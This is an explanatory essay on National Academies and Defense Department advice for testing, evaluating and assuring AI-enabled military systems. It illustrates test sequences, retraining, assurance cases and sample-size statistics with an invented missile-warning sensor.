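# National Academies advice on test and evaluation of AI-enabled military systems

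## The two studies and the military testing system they examined

Test and evaluation (T&E) is the part of building a weapon, sensor or vehicle in which people collect data on its performance and compare the results with what they required or expected, to help decide what to do next. The US armed forces have tested aircraft this way for more than seventy years. The method is less suited to AI-enabled systems, in which at least one function depends on an AI model. In 2023 the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine published two documents on this problem. One is the record of a workshop for the US Army, and the other is a committee's study for the Department of the Air Force (DAF), which contains the US Air Force and the US Space Force.

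The National Academies are a private, nongovernmental institution that advises the United States on science and technology. Congress chartered the National Academy of Sciences in 1863, and academies of engineering and medicine were added under the same charter in 1964 and 1970. Outside sponsors, often government departments, pay for much of the work and help shape the questions. According to a National Academies web page archived in 2016, staff and the sponsor draft a "statement of task" before a committee is chosen, and a governing board must approve it. The National Academies' *Principles and Practices That Guide Our Work* requires independent experts, whose identities are hidden from the committee, to review a consensus report before it is released to the sponsor or the public.

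The two 2023 documents differ in authority. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) is a consensus study report. A committee of experts adopted its findings, including that the DAF has no standard, repeatable process for testing AI, and the text represents the National Academies' position on the task. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and Justified Confidence* (2023) is the proceedings of an Army workshop, written by a rapporteur, and the opinions in it belong only to the people who voiced them. One example is the suggestion by Marvin Langston, one of the workshop's planners, that command and control may be the most complex application of AI. Peer review adds some assurance, though less than readers may assume, because National Academies guidelines ask reviewers whether the evidence and arguments are sound,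 not whether they agree with the findings.

### The Army workshop

The Deputy Assistant Secretary of the Army for Research and Technology requested the workshop, which ran from 28 to 30 September 2022. It covered command and control, the work of gathering reports, choosing a course of action and directing forces. According to the National Academies project description, the users the Army had in mind were battalion commanders and their staffs, who often work with poor connections and incomplete information and would have to trust an algorithm's help.

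The Army set three framing questions. The first was how industry and the other services have built AI into command and control, particularly for operations that span several domains, such as land, air and cyberspace. The second was how the Army defines success, measures progress and identifies gaps. The third was what obstacles stand in the way and how the Army might overcome them.

Eight invited speakers from universities, companies and research institutes gave talks on topics including statistical uncertainty, robotics, human judgement and the monitoring of models in use. None came from the Army, and the published record contains much more about methods and obstacles than about how the Army defines success. Secrecy may partly explain this. The plan called for two unclassified days and two classified days, with separate classified proceedings, so the public document may include only some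 of what the Army heard.

### The Air Force study

The second request came from Air Force Materiel Command and the 96th Test Wing, which tests air-delivered weapons, guidance and command-and-control systems at Eglin Air Force Base. The sponsors asked whether the Air Force Test Center has the technical capability and capacity to test AI-enabled systems rigorously, under operational conditions and against realistic threats. Under the National Academies statement of task, the committee was to compare the DAF's test methods with those of commercial industry, consider examples of "AI corruption" in operation and under cyberattack, and recommend research that might help detect and reduce such corruption.

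May Casterline of the chip maker NVIDIA and Thomas Longstaff of Carnegie Mellon University chaired the committee. The roster lists fourteen people, including academics, engineers from Intel and Raytheon, and John Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general. Three members left in December 2022. NVIDIA supplied several of the report's diagrams of how organisations build and update models, and it sells processors for that work. The committee discussed bias and conflicts of interest on both kick-off days, but the NVIDIA connection is still relevant where the report calls for more spending on computing.

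National Academies agendas show that the committee heard from test squadrons, Pentagon offices, national laboratories, universities and companies between April and December 2022. Members visited Eglin in March 2023, and the National Academies programme for that day included briefings on autonomy and on the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, a planned drone that would fly alongside fighters. *U.S. Department of the Air Force Must Invest in Artificial Intelligence Development* (Blatt, 2023) announced the finished report on 7 September 2023.

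The same study produced an earlier document, the National Academies' *Testing, Evaluating, and Assessing Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Systems Under Operational Conditions* (2023). It records a data-gathering workshop held in late June 2022, so it again contains individual opinions, but it gives the best view of where Air Force testers stood. Marshall Kendrick said that the 45th Test Squadron was only just getting started with AI. David Coppler of the 46th Test Squadron saw no reason to put AI behaviour into his unit's simulated aircraft until the real F-15E, F-22 and F-35 carried AI. Jane Pinelis, who led AI assurance at the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), described a four-step process for testing AI, from the bare algorithm to a full operational test. When Casterline asked Kendrick whether his squadron's requirements reflected the rigour of that process,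 Kendrick answered that his own assessment would probably look different.

### The traditional test sequence

The Air Force Test Center dates from 1951, when the service brought the testing of aircraft, missiles and other systems under one organisation, partly to reduce its accident rate. The sequence below follows the National Academies committee's account and uses an invented example, a missile-warning sensor that detects the hot exhaust of an approaching missile and sounds an alarm in the cockpit. Engineers have written its software by hand, as fixed rules about how bright a spot must be and how fast it must grow to trigger the alarm.

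The programme management office, the team in charge of the purchase, first writes a test and evaluation master plan. The plan contains thresholds (the lowest acceptable results), objectives (the results the buyer hopes for), criteria for judging the data, and the points at which officials decide whether to continue. The most important measures are the key performance parameters. For the sensor, one parameter might be the share of missiles it detects when the launch is within five kilometres, with a threshold of 95 per cent and an objective of 99. Another might limit false alarms to one in ten flying hours.

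Developmental testing takes place during engineering. Testers check whether the sensor meets its technical specifications and the terms of the contract, starting with individual parts and ending with the complete unit. They might put the detector in a heat chamber, feed recorded missile signatures to the software, then bolt the unit to an aircraft and confirm that it does not interfere with the flight controls. Flight safety is the main concern. If the sensor fails, the engineers must fix the design before testing resumes.

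Once the sensor meets its specification, it moves to operational testing, which examines whether a unit can carry out its mission with it. Representative aircrew, not specialist test pilots, fly with the sensor in conditions as close to combat as the testers can arrange, with low sun, burning vehicles on the ground and simulated launches from awkward angles. Independent evaluators judge whether the system is effective in the mission, whether it is suitable for an ordinary unit to use and maintain, and how it affects survival and lethality in combat. A sensor that detects 97 per cent of launches might still fail if its alarm is so easily confused with another that pilots react too late. A sensor that fails goes back to developmental testing, where testers re-examine the specifications and the contract.

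If the sensor passes, it can be fielded, meaning released to operational units. The service later formally declares initial operating capability, which means that a non-test unit can use the system effectively. Testing and development are complete at full operational capability, when the system has been shown to perform all its intended missions in a range of environments and the unit can maintain it as well as use it. For a complex weapon, this can come several years after initial operating capability.

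### What changes when the component contains a model

Suppose the contractor now replaces the sensor's hand-written rules with a trained model. The model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. To train it, engineers collect thousands of infrared recordings and label each one "missile" or "not a missile". A training program runs the recordings through the function and repeatedly adjusts the weights until the outputs mostly match the labels. This is machine learning, the branch of AI behind most recent advances. No engineer writes the rule that the finished model applies, and it may be hard to work out a rule from the weights.

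The engineers keep some labelled recordings out of training and use them as test data to measure how well the model does on new examples. Running the finished model on new data, as the sensor would in flight, is called inference.

A good score means little if the recordings do not resemble the conditions of use. If all the recordings came from deserts, a score of 98 per cent would be very little evidence of how the sensor performs over snow. The National Academies committee calls data sound if each example is a legitimate instance of what the sensor could receive, and complete if the examples cover the full range of possible inputs. Completeness is much harder to achieve, because rare events are difficult to record and future ones can only be simulated.

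Engineers usually address this by adding recordings from snow-covered ground and retraining, which produces a new set of weights. The committee treats the result as a new version that testers must evaluate before anyone deploys it. Regression testing, or repeating earlier tests after a change, checks whether the sensor still works over the desert.

The Air Force study is somewhat inconsistent about whether fielded AI keeps learning. The National Academies summary lists continual learning among the features that set fielded AI apart, and Blatt calls AI "self-learning". But the National Academies committee writes in chapter 4 that most current models do not learn by themselves in the field. Engineers train and test them beforehand and may retrain them later. This narrower description is more useful to a tester. The sensor's model stays the same until someone installs a new version, so the test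 organisation knows what to examine and when, although the environment the sensor observes changes in the meantime.

In its introduction, the National Academies committee sorts AI into three categories: elements, such as a target detector or route planner inside a larger system; independent systems, which combine elements to solve a defined problem; and joint cognitive systems, in which human and machine can only achieve the mission together. The missile-warning model is an element, the category whose testing is closest to ordinary component testing. The study did not cover artificial general intelligence.

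### From the test centre to acquisition

The National Academies committee meant to stay within its three tasks but ended up writing about acquisition as a whole, the process by which the DAF decides what it needs, buys it and keeps it running. Speakers told the committee more than once that the department "has a tiger by the tail", and members came to believe that they could not answer questions about testing in isolation.

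Retraining the sensor for snow, for example, requires recordings from aircraft that have flown over snow, so those aircraft need equipment to capture the data and a way to send it back. A test centre cannot add that equipment at the end, so the programme office has to include it in the requirements, possibly years before a tester sees the aircraft. The same office sets the performance figures that testers measure against. Money is also a constraint. Kendrick pointed out that a fee-for-service test organisation needs a contract before it can hire people or build anything, which makes it hard to prepare for a kind of system that no customer has yet brought in.

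The National Academies committee found that, with the possible exception of classified work, the Air Force had not bought any modern AI through its standard process for major programmes. Of the 80 Air Force projects that incorporated AI in April 2021, 74 used research and development money and six used procurement money. The committee's first task was to compare the Air Force's test methods with industry's, but project teams had improvised their own tests, so the Air Force had no settled method to compare.

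The wider scope has drawbacks. Under the National Academies' guidelines for reviewers, a report should answer its whole statement of task and not go beyond it. The public agendas list many testers, researchers and company engineers but few officials whose job is to buy aircraft or write requirements for them, so the advice on acquisition is based on less testimony than the advice on testing. Later reviews support the direction of the acquisition advice, though their recommendations are not confined to AI. The Defense Science Board (2024), a panel that advises the Pentagon, called for a move from acquisition-based testing towards continuous testing that extends into training and operations. The GAO, Congress's audit office, has recommended that the services involve testers in acquisition strategies and test weapons iteratively.

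The committee also had a precedent in the work of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up to advise on AI and defence. In 2021 the commission concluded that the testing used for older systems was "not sufficient" to show that AI would perform as intended. It wrote in *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems* that "an entirely new type of TEVV will be needed". TEVV stands for testing, evaluation, verification and validation. Verification means checking whether engineers built the system to its specification, and validation means checking whether the system meets the user's need. The commission was partly concerned about adoption, and warned that if AI systems routinely fail to work as designed, leaders will not adopt them, operators will not use them and Congress will not fund them.

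The commission recommended that every service make testing a continuous part of writing requirements, development, deployment, training and maintenance, and that it monitor systems while they run. The National Academies' Air Force committee endorsed this in its summary and in its chapter on requirements, but was more conservative than the commission about how much had to be new. It held that the systems-engineering principles behind seventy-five years of Air Force testing apply equally to AI and are the right place to start. It would drop the clean break between developmental and operational testing, and with it the idea that testing ends once a system is in service.

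## Why testing once before fielding does not fit AI

The committee argues against a fixed end to testing mainly with a thought experiment. In the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), chapter 3 of the Air Force report, the committee follows an imaginary AI capability through the existing test sequence. It assumes that almost everything goes well and finds that the process still fails after the handover to an operational unit.

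### The thought experiment

The committee makes five assumptions in the Air Force's favour. Applied to the missile-warning sensor, they are:

- The contractor has met every requirement for fitting the model into the aircraft.
- Engineers have collected and labelled all the recordings they need.
- The programme office has managed to write reasonable developmental and operational requirements.
- Developmental testers have the infrastructure to check the sensor against those requirements.
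- Operational testers can test the sensor repeatedly, and can either retrain the model themselves or go back to the contractor for changes.

The sensor therefore passes, and the test community certifies it and hands it to a squadron, which must now use and maintain it. Unlike a pump, which needs inspection and replacement of worn parts, the sensor's model needs people to monitor its performance, retrain it when conditions change and certify the new version. According to the National Academies committee, operational units have no infrastructure for this work, no requirement to do it and nobody with the right training. The squadron therefore cannot keep the sensor up to date, even though every test went as planned.

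The argument depends on models needing continued attention after fielding. The committee considers it certain that deployed models will meet conditions absent from their training data and behave in unanticipated ways. That is reasonable for a sensor that may fly over desert one month and snow the next. It is less obvious for a model that sorts maintenance forms with a fixed layout, and the thought experiment does not allow for such cases.

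The thought experiment shows that some organisation must look after a model once it is in service, but not that every squadron must. Squadrons do not repair the software of ordinary aircraft. When a fielded system fails, as the committee describes, crews trust the test community to find the fault and fix it. The same arrangement could work for a model, but its failures are harder to see. A broken sensor usually shows a fault light, but a working sensor whose model overlooks missiles against snow gives no warning, so somebody has to compare the model's outputs with what was really there. The committee adds that many forward units will lack the high-bandwidth links needed to send data home for retraining, so some of them may have to retrain and retest in the field. At a well-connected base, a central team could do most of the work.

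### How AI differs from earlier systems

The National Academies summary lists eleven differences between AI and the systems the Air Force is used to testing, several of them about timing. For AI, there is no clear boundary between developmental and operational testing, or between initial and follow-on operational tests. Developers work in short, repeated cycles and release updates continuously, so testing has to keep pace. The summary also says that fielded systems learn and need built-in instruments to record how their performance changes.

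AI differs in other ways that affect test evidence. A model's results depend heavily on data, which may be skewed, corrupted or incomplete. The model may have to work in a setting unlike the one it was trained for. Its behaviour is statistical, and its reasoning is hard to explain or audit. Enemies can also attack the model itself, and testers need new methods to detect such attacks.

Much of the first group applies to any modern software. The committee attributes the DAF's move away from "waterfall" development, in which each stage finishes before the next begins, largely to the growing role of software in its systems. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) makes a sharper distinction, treating AI that follows human-written rules as "just software", which testers can handle with standard methods, and reserving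 its new advice for machine learning.

The guidebook also makes a more technical argument. An aircraft's performance usually changes smoothly with altitude, speed and weather, and engineers know from physics where to expect exceptions, such as near the speed of sound. Testers can therefore test the aircraft under a limited number of well-chosen conditions and estimate its performance between them, a method called design of experiments. Suppose the original sensor, with its hand-written rules, detects 97 per cent of launches when the sun is 10 degrees above the horizon and 96 per cent at 20 degrees. Testers could reasonably expect a similar figure at 15 degrees.

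A small change in the input to a trained model can produce a very different output, and failures may be scattered between the tested points. Usually no theory predicts where they are, so design of experiments tends to make these systems look more predictable than they are. The Department of Defense advises testers to measure average and worst-case performance separately, and to look for the worst cases with a search in which each result determines the next test. Even if the squadron never leaves the desert, a single test campaign can miss failures that a later search or an actual flight would reveal.

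The committee would keep systems-engineering principles such as MIL-STD-882, the military standard for identifying, classifying and controlling hazards. A draft revision adds a section on AI, including an index of how critical the AI is, which determines how rigorous the software checks must be. A safety engineer would still start by asking what happens if the sensor misses a missile, and the answer would determine how much checking the model gets.

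### Whether fielded systems learn

The item on continual learning needs correcting because chapter 4 of the Air Force report says that most current models do not learn in the field. The summary also says that requirements are hard to define because performance could change as the system takes in more data. A fixed model's performance can change only if the data it receives changes.

A fixed detector will normally give the same output for exactly the same input. Its performance is still statistical, because testers can only give a probability that it will be right across the huge variety of inputs it may receive. Repeating a flight may also give a different result, because testers cannot recreate a scene down to the last pixel. The guidebook calls this practical irreproducibility.

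The thought experiment still holds, since it does not depend on the model teaching itself. The need for data, the difficulty of explaining outputs and the threat of attack also remain. The call for continuous testing still applies, but more narrowly. A fixed model needs constant monitoring, but it needs formal retesting only when engineers change it or when conditions go beyond those already tested. This is much less work than repeatedly certifying a system that changes itself.

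The Department of Defense notes in its guidebook that systems built on machine learning can continue to learn during operation, and that regression tests must then cover worst-case as well as average performance. Testers have to find out whether a system will keep learning before they can estimate the cost of testing it.

### The comparison with commercial practice

The National Academies committee sets the DAF beside commercial organisations that it calls "AI-ready", meaning that they can safely, reliably and continuously create and deploy AI-enabled systems. The main contrasts are:

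| Subject | Commercial organisations | DAF |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Large early investments; data easy to find and to form into training sets | Large investments in access to data; little rigour or tooling for creating, tracking and improving datasets |
| Infrastructure | Model-building as a manufacturing process, on secure and scalable systems | Ad hoc and inconsistent investment in computing and data management |
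| Requirements | Based on specific uses and divided up with testing in mind | Functional requirements, apparently written without considering testing |
| Simulation and deployment | Continuous development and monitoring, with a deployed fleet and large-scale simulation | Ad hoc simulation that does not scale; a deployment process poorly aligned with the AI life cycle |

The word "apparently" is necessary because the printed table describes DAF requirements as "not developed without considering test and evaluation". Read literally, this double negative means that test and evaluation were considered, but the context suggests that the committee meant the opposite.

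The comparison has weaknesses. The commercial column by definition describes organisations that already succeed at deploying AI, so it does not represent the average company. The committee says the table is not comprehensive and that commercial testing of AI is "still very much a field under development". The table contains no measured results, such as failure rates. The committee's commercial evidence came from briefings by defence contractors building test tools, by NVIDIA's autonomous-vehicle safety group and by a working group on international standards.

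NVIDIA influenced the table as well as the eight diagrams that precede it. The company told the committee that it treats producing neural networks as a manufacturing process and regards its infrastructure as an "AI factory". The committee then lists manufacturing as a feature of commercial practice in general.

NVIDIA's briefing also included the claim that two components that each fail at a rate of 10⁻ⁿ fail together at a rate of 10⁻²ⁿ. This holds only if their failures are independent. For example, if two detectors each miss one missile in 1,000 and their misses are independent, both will miss the same missile once in a million launches (10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶). Two neural networks may not be independent, however. If both were trained on the same desert recordings, both may fail over snow. NVIDIA calls these common cause failures, and the committee reports that no known technology can analyse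 them in deep neural networks.

The proposed alternative pairs a neural network with rule-based software and adds an arbiter, software that chooses between their outputs. NVIDIA claims a failure rate of 10⁻²ⁿ for this arrangement, provided that engineers have shown the two parts to be diverse and sufficiently free from common causes of failure. That condition is demanding. For example, the sensor's old hand-written rules and its new model would both miss a launch if ice covered the lens they share. Testing alone could hardly confirm the claimed rate either. Testers would need about three million independent trials without a miss to be 95 per cent confident that the miss rate is no more than one in a million.

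These points weaken the case for copying the practices in the commercial column. An autonomous-vehicle developer can collect data from a large fleet on public roads every day, but the Air Force cannot do the same with missile launches. The committee's finding that the DAF was unprepared still stands, since it came mostly from the department's own test leaders.

### What the committee found missing

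Finding 3-2 is that the DAF has no standard and repeatable process for acquiring, developing, integrating, testing or sustaining AI. The few examples the committee knew of, such as Project Maven, were capabilities added to existing programmes after fielding. One speaker told the committee, "We are not classically trained to do this [type of] T&E." The committee still thought the DAF was no further behind than most other government organisations, and expected it to catch up fairly quickly if its leaders made AI testing a priority.

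Finding 3-3 is about the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), the Pentagon office that independently oversees operational testing, which in 2023 had not published formal guidance on AI for the whole department. An official from the office said this was because its established test designs were insufficient for AI, it had nothing equally proven to replace them, and the field had almost no military studies to draw on. He also asked how much testing is enough, a question the committee repeats in its summary.

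According to Finding 3-4, AI capabilities lack a clear distinction between developmental and operational test phases. The committee is unclear about whether this is a fault. It lists the lack of a boundary as one of the natural differences between AI and earlier systems, but in a footnote it asks officials to explore organisational solutions to the lack of "clear lines and lanes". Both views can be correct, because engineers may need operational data throughout development while the two test communities still need to know who is responsible for each decision.

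The committee concluded from these findings that the lack of formal guidance is a considerable challenge for the DAF (Conclusion 3-1). In Recommendation 3-2, it asks the department's leaders to prioritize AI testing and make "a radical shift" to continuous technical integration, from design through maintenance in service. The recommendation is compatible with the claim that the old principles still apply, provided that the principles are ways of reasoning about requirements and hazards and the shift is in when people do the work and who takes part.

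The committee also endorsed a DOT&E rule that testers should put a substantive update to a mission-critical or safety-critical system through an operational test before it is fielded. This "mini-OT" could take place in a digital twin, a detailed simulation of the real system. Based on experience with Maven and the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the CDAO's predecessor, the committee expected most later versions to need less testing than earlier ones, with the amount depending on how much had changed.

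### Guidance issued since 2023

The gap in Finding 3-3 has since narrowed considerably. The CDAO's test and evaluation frameworks came first, and the committee had already recommended that the DAF use them until formal policy arrived. They cover subjects such as systems integration, human-system integration and operational testing. According to the summary of the operational framework in the Department of Defense's guidebook, existing methods are insufficient because they assume that a few test points can predict performance. The CDAO recommends continuous measurement after deployment, gradual release to selected users, and performance thresholds that trigger intervention.

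These frameworks are advisory. The CDAO also cautions in them that current modelling and simulation are not yet ready for testing AI in a mission context, which affects the committee's "mini-OT". A simulator that the department has approved for conventional systems will probably need new approval for AI. Until it has that approval, a simulated retest of the missile-warning sensor would be weaker evidence than the committee implied.

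Binding policy followed on 9 December 2024, when the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) took effect. It covers operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Live-fire testing examines how well a system survives attack and how lethal it is. The manual applies to every part of the department and to all of its standard acquisition routes. It carries out policy set by *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), which took effect the same day. According to the Defense Acquisition University's briefing *DOT&E OT&E/LFT&E Instruction Overview* (2024), the instruction overrides any conflicting text on operational and live-fire testing in the older DoD Instruction 5000.89.

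The manual requires a programme to have a data plan that separates four sets of data. For the sensor, developers would have training recordings and a validation set for tuning the training process, and would share a third set, the test data, with the testers. The testers would keep a fourth, independent set to themselves. It would contain no recording from the other three and would include unfamiliar conditions, such as snow. The contractor never sees this set, so it cannot adjust the model to do well on it.

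Testing must also keep pace with the model's development and continue while the system is in service. The Department of Defense requires programme managers to write a maintenance plan with the criteria that will trigger further testing after fielding. The test strategy must include a plan to monitor changes in the design or environment. Test organisations must help monitor the fielded system and promptly detect changes in its input data.

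This largely answers the thought experiment, although the manual assigns its procedures to acquisition executives, programme managers and test organisations, not to the squadron. The programme office must now plan for the model's life in service, but planning alone does not provide the people or equipment.

Many of the manual's provisions use "must", but it lists tests on the AI model by itself only as things that testing "may include". DOT&E can approve exceptions for programmes under its oversight. The manual also excludes reinforcement learning, in which a model learns a strategy for achieving a goal through trial and error, and generative AI, which produces material such as text and images. These systems still fall under the general instruction, but the manual has no equivalent AI-specific procedures for them.

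According to the manual, training involves chance, so the same recordings can produce different models on different runs. A sensor retrained for snow may therefore perform worse over the desert, perhaps only in rare circumstances that a shortened test would miss. This casts doubt on the committee's hope that later versions will need less testing. Shorter retests may be sensible for a tool that suggests images for an analyst to review, but they are harder to justify when a missed detection could lead to the loss of an aircraft.

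The department has issued advice instead of orders for developmental testing. DAU's *Policies and Guides Change Log* dates the AI guidebook to 27 February 2025. The guidebook recommends bringing testers in early, checking that requirements are testable and using formal methods, which are mathematical techniques that can sometimes bound a model's worst errors. It also advises programmes to keep the test teams and equipment they would normally reduce or close after fielding. It leaves generative AI and a fuller treatment of reinforcement learning for future editions. A companion guidebook on autonomous systems from the Department of Defense (2025) also recommends continuous testing.

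The policy thus still contains the boundary that the committee found unclear for AI, with DOT&E responsible for one side and the research and engineering office for the other. *DoW Manual 5000.103* (2026), issued by the Pentagon under its new name, the Department of War, sets procedures for developmental cyber testing and draws its authority from the older Instruction 5000.89.

General weapons policy has been slower to change. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) called for updates to help modernise testing. ExecutiveGov reported that the auditors found existing policies omitted early and iterative testing, continuing feedback from users, digital twins and the linked data that support them. According to GAO, the department agreed with the first recommendation and, as of March 2026, planned to revise its policies by the end of the year.

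### Whether a programme team could use the guidance

In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) examined whether a programme team can find guidance and turn it into a plan under the software acquisition pathway, the Pentagon's main route for buying software in short development cycles. They traced two invented programmes through the pathway's planning phase. One was an AI system that runs on computers close to the fighting and combines imagery, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a human operator. The other, a conventional flight-planning program, served as a control. If the guidance worked for flight planning but not for targeting, that would suggest a problem specific to AI rather than one with the pathway in general.

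The researchers considered five planning problems: data, testing, cybersecurity and traceability, life-cycle management, and human oversight. They rated the support for each as explicit, partial or absent. An explicit rating required something a team could act on, such as a direct mandate, an assigned role or a decision trigger. For the targeting system, they rated support for testing as explicit and support for the other four as partial.

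Even the rating for testing depended on the CDAO's supplementary guidance. The core instructions call for continuous integration, automated data collection and reusable test scripts, but are less specific about how to set acceptance standards for a system whose performance varies with conditions. A team that overlooked the CDAO documents might therefore plan tests suited to ordinary software. On life-cycle management, Lugo and Davis found no standard criteria for detecting changes in the data or deciding when to retrain and reauthorise a model. They warned that a team might treat a retrained model as a routine software update.

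One researcher, chosen for his acquisition experience, made all the study's ratings, so we don't know whether another expert would agree. The programmes were imaginary and the analysis stopped at planning, so the study can show which instructions are unclear, but not how often they cause real programmes to go wrong.

A more serious problem is that the list, compiled in November 2025, omits DoD Manual 5000.101 and the February 2025 guidebook, although both were already public. The manual would have given the rating for testing a firmer basis, since its requirements are binding. Its absence also lends some support to the researchers' complaint that guidance on AI is scattered, because someone who knows the field searched the official repositories and still produced a list without the most relevant order. The manual also requires retest criteria, which might have improved the life-cycle rating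 under the study's own definition of explicit support. Each programme would still have to decide how large a fall in detections should require retesting the sensor.

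## Justified confidence, trustworthiness and assurance

The drop in detections that triggers a retest depends on who is relying on the sensor and how sure they need to be that it works. A pilot, a test engineer and a general approving a deployment need to know different things before relying on it. The National Academies committee discusses these differences in chapter 3 of the Air Force report and argues that the military's usual idea of trust does not suit AI.

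### From trust to justified confidence

When a squadron receives a new aircraft or a software update, its crews trust it from the start. The committee attributes this to Air Force testers' seventy-year record and to a standard sequence of tests that crews understand. Crews then learn about expected failures in class and practise in simulators and in the air. They adapt fairly quickly even to complex equipment such as terrain-following radar, which guides an aircraft low over hills. The committee describes trust in hardware as a yes-or-no matter.

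It gives two reasons why this does not carry over to AI. It describes the technology as black-box, self-learning and adaptive, and it says testers have no established procedures for AI, so people cannot yet rely on their approval as much. The lack of procedures is the stronger reason, since most fielded models are not self-learning. The sensor example also suggests that a pilot cannot learn from a simple yes that the sensor is reliable over desert but not over snow.

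Justified confidence is confidence in proportion to the evidence about how a system behaves in a stated use. The committee defines it more broadly, as the certainty that direct evidence from design and operational tests can support, plus how well a system can be expected to justify its decisions. The second part describes explainability, which is a different property. A pilot would have good grounds to rely on a sensor that detected 99 per cent of launches in thousands of realistic trials, even if it gave no reason for any alarm.

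According to the National Academies committee, justified confidence means different things at different levels. Testers set internal conditions that a system must meet before they release it. Operators care less about results from controlled tests than about whether the system works in the field and what happens when it degrades or fails. Before approving deployment of high-risk systems such as AI-enabled weapons, policymakers want to know how the system is expected to behave, what its limits are, how it could fail and what the consequences could be.

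The committee expects users to keep adjusting their confidence in a system for as long as they use it, and expects good performance on low-risk tasks to make them more confident about high-risk ones. That prediction is plausible, but success on an easy task justifies confidence in a hard one only as far as the two tasks are alike. Correctly sorting ten thousand photographs of parked aircraft, for example, is little evidence that a model can find a camouflaged missile launcher.

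### Trustworthy and assured systems

The committee took much of its vocabulary from David Tate of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that runs federally funded research centres. Tate (2021), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, argued that "trust" covers several different things, and that engineers cannot build any of the important ones into a system through design and testing alone. He calls a system trustworthy to the extent that it meets three conditions:

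- When people use it correctly, it dependably does its intended job well.
- When people use it correctly, it dependably avoids doing undesirable things.
- The people who are meant to work with it dependably use it correctly.

A machine can work as designed and still fail the last condition. Tate's example is a self-driving car that sometimes needs its driver to act suddenly after hours of boredom. He also cites software for reading medical images, which helped physicians identify cancers in controlled experiments. But in clinical practice it raised costs without improving detection, and some patients' outcomes were worse. One explanation is that people behave differently when they know they are in an experiment. The same could happen in a flight test, where the crew know that a simulated missile launch is coming.

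A system is assured when the relevant authorities have enough justified confidence in its trustworthiness to authorise its use in specified contexts. Assurance therefore depends on whose confidence matters, how much confidence they need given the risks and benefits, and how much the evidence supports. A trustworthy system may lack assurance because nobody has the evidence to show that it is trustworthy. Tate compares this to early civil engineering, when it was often easier to build a bridge than to know how much weight it could carry.

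People may also trust a system for reasons that have little to do with its trustworthiness. When American Airlines brought the Boeing 737 Max back into service, it publicised the presence of the company's president and the captain's wife on the first flight. This may have reassured passengers, but it was irrelevant to regulators.

Engineers set out the argument for a system in an assurance case, which connects claims to evidence. Tate views the purpose of testing as producing that evidence. A short assurance argument for the missile-warning sensor, with invented figures, might start with the claim that, by day over desert, the sensor detects at least 95 per cent of missiles launched within five kilometres, gives no more than one false alarm in ten flying hours, and warns crews in a way that lets them react in time.

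The evidence comes from an operational test in which the sensor detected 297 of 300 simulated launches and gave five false alarms in 200 flying hours. Ordinary aircrew flew the aircraft and reacted in time to all but two of the 297 genuine alarms.

The inference is the reason these results support the claim. If the sensor detected only 95 per cent of launches, the chance of three or fewer misses in a test of 300 would be less than one in a thousand. Five false alarms in 200 hours is well below the limit of 20. Since the crews were not specialists, other squadrons should react about as well. A reviewer can challenge each step, for example by asking whether the simulated launches looked like real ones. The argument does not support flying over snow, so the authority should approve the sensor only for daytime use over desert. An AI agent that can take many kinds of action would need many more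 claims.

### Other definitions of assurance

The committee recommends that the DAF adopt Tate's framework. In Recommendation 3-4, it also asks the department to work with the CDAO on a definition of AI assurance. That definition should consider whether a system is trustworthy, appropriately explainable, ethical in the context of its deployment and fair to its users, and whether testers can characterise the biases in its context, algorithms and datasets.

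These criteria are more realistic than an academic definition the National Academies committee quotes just before them, which requires a system to be "explainable to a layman" and "unbiased in its learning". Every dataset is skewed in some way, but engineers can often measure and report the skew.

Recommendation 3-4 differs from Tate's framework by making explainability a criterion in itself. For Tate, explanations are useful when they help operators rely on a system appropriately or give somebody more confidence in a claim. A pilot with seconds to avoid a missile has no time for an explanation, although an accident investigator might need one. The recommendation also leaves out the most useful part of Tate's definition, that a particular authority must be convinced to a level that suits the risk.

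A later proposal from the Pentagon is closer to Tate. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, define assurance as grounds for sufficient confidence that a system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks. The definition applies only while the system operates within its defined scope, and it covers the whole life of the system. Most of the paper's contributors worked at the CDAO. They divide the work into three phases:

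1. Developers prepare for assurance by describing the system and its conditions of use, writing the claims, and deciding what evidence they need and who will review it.
2. They establish assurance by testing the system, fixing the problems they find and testing again, until the reviewers accept the main claim.
3. They maintain assurance by monitoring the fielded system, controlling which version each unit has, investigating incidents, and reassessing the system at regular intervals and after major changes.

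Retraining the sensor for snow would send it back to the second phase, and possibly to the first, because the claim about desert flying would need rewriting.

Kapusta and colleagues also want to combine reviews that specialists now carry out separately. They describe a robot that passes a security test for ordinary software vulnerabilities and a safety review of its mechanical parts. Neither team checks whether an attacker could make the robot move dangerously by manipulating its sensor inputs. A single assurance case would make that gap easier to see.

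The framework does not set acceptable levels of performance or risk, specify test methods or assign responsibilities. Its developers acknowledge that programmes need more detail before they can apply it, and they do not report a trial on a real system. *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, from the British defence laboratory Dstl, describes assurance as providing "a compelling case" for the trustworthiness of a system or algorithm. That definition also leaves open how much evidence is enough.

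### How much testing is enough?

Statistics can answer this for a simple claim about a success rate. Suppose that testers want to show with 95 per cent confidence that the sensor detects at least 99 per cent of launches. If its true detection rate is *p*, the chance that it detects *n* launches in a row is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *p*ⁿ. Testers need enough trials that a sensor with a true rate of only 99 per cent would have no more than a 5 per cent chance of getting through without a miss:

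0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1

They therefore need 299 trials without a failure. The same calculation gives the other figures below.

| Success rate to be shown with 95% confidence | Trials needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |

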